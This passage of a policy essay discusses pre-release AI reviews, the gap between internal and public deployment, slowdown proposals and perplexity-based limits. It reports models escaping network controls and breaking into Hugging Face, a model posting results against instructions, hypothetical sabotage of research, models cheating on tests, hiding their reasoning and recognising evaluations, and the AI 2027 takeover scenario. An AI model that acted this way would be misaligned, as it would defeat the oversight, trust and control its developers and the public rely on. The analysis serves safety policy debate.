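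Semafor argues that critics make too much of the scheme's secrecy. In its view, there is little to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and the scheme is mainly useful for giving the government a head start in attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a plausible account of what the NSA gets from early access, but it weakens the case for calling the scheme a safety review, because an agency can benefit from seeing a model a month early without making the public any safer.

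The government could also say which hacking abilities trigger a review without revealing how it measures them. De Mooy notes that American export controls have long worked this way, with public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, and classified assessment methods. She thinks the government should publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Days after the June order, however, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

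### Licensing and private verification

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and later criticised the administration's handling of frontier models, opposes a licensing body like the one that approves American medicines. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one agency to understand. A regulator can test a drug for its few intended uses, but the same AI model may be used to write software and give medical advice. Ball also argues that a licensing body would concentrate too much power, and that both the AI industry and its opponents would try to capture it.

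The argument is strong against an agency that must certify a model as safe for every purpose, but weaker against a narrow review of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons capable of mass killing, dangers that government specialists already study. Ball himself wants public money for CAISI to test for such national security risks. The remaining disagreement is over whether the testers should be able to block a release.

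Ball would add a network of private organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, to inspect companies and check their safety claims. Competition among them would avoid a single point of political control. But they depend on developers for access, and Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. The two approaches could work together, with private auditors examining companies' processes year-round and a government team testing models for a few dangerous abilities before each launch.

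### Bills in Congress and the problem of the deadline

Several proposals would give some part of the government a legal power to stop a release. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Review before release | Who could stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA tests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or radiological weapons; 30 days, with a possible 30 more | The NSA, whose recommendations a developer would generally have to carry out first | Introduced on 10 November; with two House committees |
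| Senate negotiators' draft | Not set out in early reports, which describe a legal duty of care for AI companies | The federal government | Under negotiation in September |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer's own tests, with regular checks by registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Early private draft, shared with members of Congress |

Gottheimer introduced the American AI Security Act with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would also require a new review after a substantial change to a model. The bill covers most of what a binding review needs, but it would let a developer launch if the government missed its deadline. Suppose the NSA has one testing team that needs three weeks for each model, and three companies submit models on the same day.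 The third review would finish after 63 days, three days past the longest possible deadline, so that company could launch before its review was finished. Such a queue is a realistic worry because the American government's existing scheme has no new money, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Companies can therefore schedule a launch for the day a fixed review window closes, and the reviewers, who know the date, will concentrate on what they can finish. De Mooy still favours automatic release when time runs out, because otherwise officials could block a model indefinitely by doing nothing. She would require a government that wants more time to name its legal authority and state its reasons. Automatic release suits a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw if a late test goes badly, but published weights can't be withdrawn, so their release should wait for approval. For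 the hardest cases, a law could give vetted partners access when the deadline passes and withhold the model from the public until officials decide.

Anthropic's draft limits officials the most. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a judge could halt a model only if there was a foreseeable danger that it would soon cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Other agencies could not suspend a model. A law like this would have prevented the June order, because the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge first.

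These terms would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but they might also prevent reasonable ones. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its testers couldn't rule out that the model would give significant help with biological weapons. That kind of doubt is often the best evidence available before a launch, and it probably wouldn't convince a judge that there was a near-term risk. Companies also have an interest in making their own products hard to block.

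The bills also raise a dispute over state law. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), and Anthropic's would override some of them. A bipartisan House draft from June would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). OpenAI wants one national standard, while Anthropic opposes scrapping state laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong. A federal law with a weak review could leave the public with less information than California now requires.

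Eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves and dislikes anything that might slow the industry (AP, 2026, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*). If he vetoed a bill requiring review before release and every member voted, its supporters would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

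## Delaying public release while internal use continues

A company that has to wait before selling a model can usually keep using it internally. Staged release, tiered access and pre-deployment review all control outsiders' access. Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it, and for 105 days when Fable 5 became available to the public. Some critics say these practices come too late, because a powerful model can do serious harm before anyone outside the company has used it. Others argue that delaying release can add to the danger.

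### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* set out the first objection in January 2025. A powerful AI model can hurt people who never use it, whereas car makers crash-test their products mainly to protect the people who buy them. Thieves can copy the model's weights, and employees can misuse it for ideological or practical reasons. The model may also pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers, and it could do this during training, before any release test.

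A company that decides not to release a model because of a test result prevents misuse by customers but doesn't reduce the risk of theft. Ending internal use would also prevent misuse by staff, but the weights would be worth stealing for as long as they existed. In an earlier CFG essay, *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků adds that developers may build dangerous models on purpose to study them, or discover only after training that a model is too dangerous to sell.

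OpenAI's two July 2026 disclosures support METR's point about unintended goals. The models that broke into Hugging Face and the one that posted its results to a public contest against instructions were versions customers couldn't use. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the break-in to an aeroplane on a test flight falling on people who weren't passengers.

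Sabotage is hypothetical, unlike the break-in, but it would be harder to notice because a company would have trouble telling a sabotaged experiment from one that failed on its own. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote over 80% of its internal code, and Transformer describes how a model in that position could alter numbers, hide inconvenient results or steer researchers into dead ends.

The safeguards that protect the public often don't apply inside the company. A malicious employee could plan an attack with a test version of the model that refuses few requests. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written papers with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, say that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, argues in *The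 Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must cover risky uses inside companies as well as public releases. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act only partly require this.

METR wanted companies to keep pre-deployment tests, which can prevent a good deal of misuse by customers. It also wanted them to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, forecast what a model will be able to do before training it, guard the weights better, monitor their own staff's use, and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview in February was a small step in that direction. Earlier testing should ease deployment pressure, since a problem found in February doesn't conflict with a launch in April. But it would also create some pressure, because engineers who want a better tool will be waiting for the result.

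### The case against delaying release alone

In June 2026, a writer at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, argued that well-meant delays might be doing harm. The argument in AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* runs as follows:

1. A company uses its best model internally to do AI research, and the model helps to build a more capable successor.
2. The company releases the successor. If the successor is able and inclined to seize power, it does. Otherwise the company puts it to work on AI research, and the cycle repeats.
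3. The successor's goals depend heavily on the model that built it, so a dangerous flaw enters while that work is still internal.
4. A model capable of seizing power may also be capable of appearing safe in tests, or of outmanoeuvring the people who want to hold it back.
5. Delaying public release therefore does nothing about the stage at which the flaw arises.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, whose goals differ from those of its makers. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. Its descendants don't kill humanity until 2030, but a safety test that year would come far too late.

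Delaying public release also means that voters and officials can't react to abilities they haven't seen, a small group has sole use of the strongest systems, and outside researchers don't get a better model to study and work with. The writer thinks that a programme for selected partners, such as Project Glasswing, misses most of the benefits of public release. The writer tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

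### How large the hidden gap is

Evidence on the gap improved in November, when METR published an analysis based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's range was about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and it attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. This is the best support so far for the claim that a gap hides progress from society, although Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, partly to avoid showing others how to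 go faster.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used METR's chart to estimate that Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones by about 5 points on average between late February and late September. The points are on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index. Claude models gained 10 points on it between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. At that pace, 5 points is about four months of progress, or about two months if progress is twice as fast.

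A release delay of the same length conceals more progress as development speeds up. At double the pace, the 63 days between Anthropic restricting Mythos Preview and selling Fable 5 would contain as much progress as 126 days did before.

### Misuse, rivals and delay as a first step

The most obvious objection the AI Futures writer raises to the argument is that a public release helps criminals. The writer accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but thinks its effect over one to five years is unclear. Gradual release teaches society about the risks and lets more defenders use the tool, so a long delay followed by a sudden release could leave people less prepared than a series of small steps. On this reasoning, Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

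That conclusion depends on counting only global catastrophes. The writer judges that Mythos posed little risk of one, and Anthropic had also rated the catastrophic risk as low. But over 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced it, and criminals can do serious damage to hospitals and banks without threatening civilisation. Someone who cares about ordinary crime has good reason to prefer a short delay.

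Tiered access also weakens the objection, which is much stronger against withholding a model entirely. Fable 5 let the public see most of what Anthropic's best model could do, and so learn how capable AI had become, while classifiers blocked its hacking abilities. The writer suggests a similar approach for biology, where refusals hinder defenders less than they do in cybersecurity.

The writer thinks faster AI research by rivals is plausibly the biggest downside of public release. Competitors can use a released model to automate their own research or train on its answers, which brings dangerous systems closer and shrinks the leader's lead. Developers can try to block such uses, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The writer guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this downside, but the case for release would be weaker if the leader planned to use its lead for safety work.

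Delaying release might also be a first step toward slowing development. OpenAI and Anthropic both postponed training in the second half of the year, which partly fits that hope. But OpenAI's pauses followed a review of its own security and a model's escape from network controls, and Anthropic's chief executive gave other reasons for slowing down. Holding back Mythos may have made later delays easier to accept, though no public evidence shows that it did.

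Brinton proposes letting companies use only publicly released models for their internal research, which would directly close the gap between internal use and public release. The AI Futures writer favours a similar order for models nearly able to automate AI research. Brinton's rule would greatly increase the pressure to deploy. A late launch already costs a company sales, and under the rule it would also delay the next model, giving managers a second reason to approve weak safeguards. Regulators would also have to decide whether releasing Fable 5 counted as releasing Mythos 5.

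### What staff at Anthropic and OpenAI fear

On 24 November, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions. They said the systems had been difficult or even impossible to control in some tests, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

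The two main worries Daily Sabah summarises are that reinforcement learning can teach models to cheat on tests or get around restrictions, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

In the staff debate, some think the problems are fixable, while others would keep future models for internal use or stop training new ones. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* also describes the option of offering strong models only through applications for businesses, science and mathematics. That would resemble Claude Security, which gives customers Mythos's results without letting them steer it.

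An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. Anthropic therefore agrees with METR and the AI Futures writer about internal-only use. Keeping the best models inside would remove the pressure to launch them, but a few hundred researchers would still be using systems that their own colleagues find hard to control.

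The two dozen sources are anonymous and make up a small share of the two companies' staff. Their account is still credible, because neither spokesperson disputed the main concern and OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the month before over its behaviour in tests. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said the American people deserved to hear from the employees directly.

### Amodei's plan to slow development

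In September, Dario Amodei had called for slower development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly behaved models could already do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

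He explained that he had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from their faults. Today's models do show deception and cheating, so an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
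- Democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step of Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to follow. Evaluators wouldn't delay anything by themselves. They would affect the pressure to deploy by letting rivals believe one another, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model firms find restraint harder to sustain when each can hide what it has built. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk backed Amodei but expected research to continue at full speed while companies held new capabilities back from the public, the outcome the AI Futures writer had warned against.

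Governments were less receptive. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and Chinese state media called the plan an attempt to hold China back. Amodei himself insists that China must not overtake the United States.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) turns the idea into principles for a federal law. He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit'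 on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which Amodei said could grow.

The wait matters most when development is fastest. The table shows how many generations of models a company could produce in a year if each model builds the next one and the company makes no progress while it waits.

| Time to build each generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
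|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

Anthropic's 14-day wait would hardly slow a company that spends three months developing each model. A 90-day wait would limit the company to about four models a year, however quickly AI learns to develop them. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because people and older models would continue doing research during the wait.

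Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, raises two problems with Anthropic's version. The rule exempts safety and security research, and the company decides what counts as safety research. Outsiders also can't verify the company's compliance with the rule or its six-week delay to training the next model. Embedded evaluators could verify both if they are free to publish what they find. The blogger still believes Anthropic moved the training date, because its share prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

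Such a waiting period restricts research but not sales, so it could increase the pressure to deploy. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and can't cancel about 80% of it, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. If the company can't use a new model for research for 90 days, it has a strong reason to earn money from it in the meantime. The public would then see new models earlier relative to the company's own research, as the AI Futures writer wants, but there would be less time for outside testing. A 90-day wait that began when staff got Mythos Preview on 24 February would have ended on 25 May, two weeks before Fable 5 went on sale.

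Some critics want much more, including Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's strategy of leading the field so that other developers copy its precautions also gives those developers a reason to race.

### A shared limit based on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed limiting how good the underlying model may become. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggests that companies track perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model text that it hasn't seen in training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Then:

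log-perplexity = −(average of the natural logarithms of those probabilities)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. On OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and GPT-4 had about 0.91, or 40%. Models that scored below 0.8 were much better at hacking and mathematics, and one that scored about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking proofs.

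Pachocki expects further powerful abilities at a perplexity score of around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before anyone passes it, such as developing a successor to the tools that look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. He has not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, according to UA.News.

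Pachocki concedes that the measure has weaknesses. Companies use different test data, and OpenAI's figures come from its private code, which no competitor can run. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score. As models approach it, small reductions in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability, so a limit set slightly too low could allow much more capable models.

### Kaplan's objections

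Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Claude's scores and arguing that the measure misses too much. IT之家's Chinese report on the reply, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, includes his comparison of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
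| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at reasoning and long tasks without changing how well the underlying model predicts text. Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* about OpenAI's graph, which shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 nearly three years later.

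Kaplan also warns that companies could game the measure once it became a limit, for example by training less on the kind of text in the test. A limit on prediction alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which worries employees because flawed rewards can teach models to cheat. He notes that Anthropic's larger recent models score better on automated tests of misbehaviour, with Haiku 5.5 at 3.19 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67, where lower is better. But larger models are also better at recognising tests, which could explain some of the improvement.

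Kaplan's objections show that a limit shouldn't rest on perplexity alone. Pachocki had also asked for other measurements and had said that perplexity doesn't capture reasoning. They still disagree about how much weight to give perplexity. Kaplan would combine capability benchmarks, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI speeds up research, embedded auditors and a wait before internal use. This would be harder to game than a single number, but also harder for rival companies to agree on.

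A perplexity limit would remove much of the reason to rush toward a larger underlying model, at least for companies that had reached it. They would still compete on products built from their existing models, so launches could come faster. Companies further behind would meanwhile catch up, and in race models such as that of Armstrong and colleagues, competitors are most tempted to cut safety when the race is close. A limit would ease that temptation only if companies could not pass it until their monitoring met the agreed standard. If companies also had to wait before using a new model for their own research, they would gain less from finishing it first.
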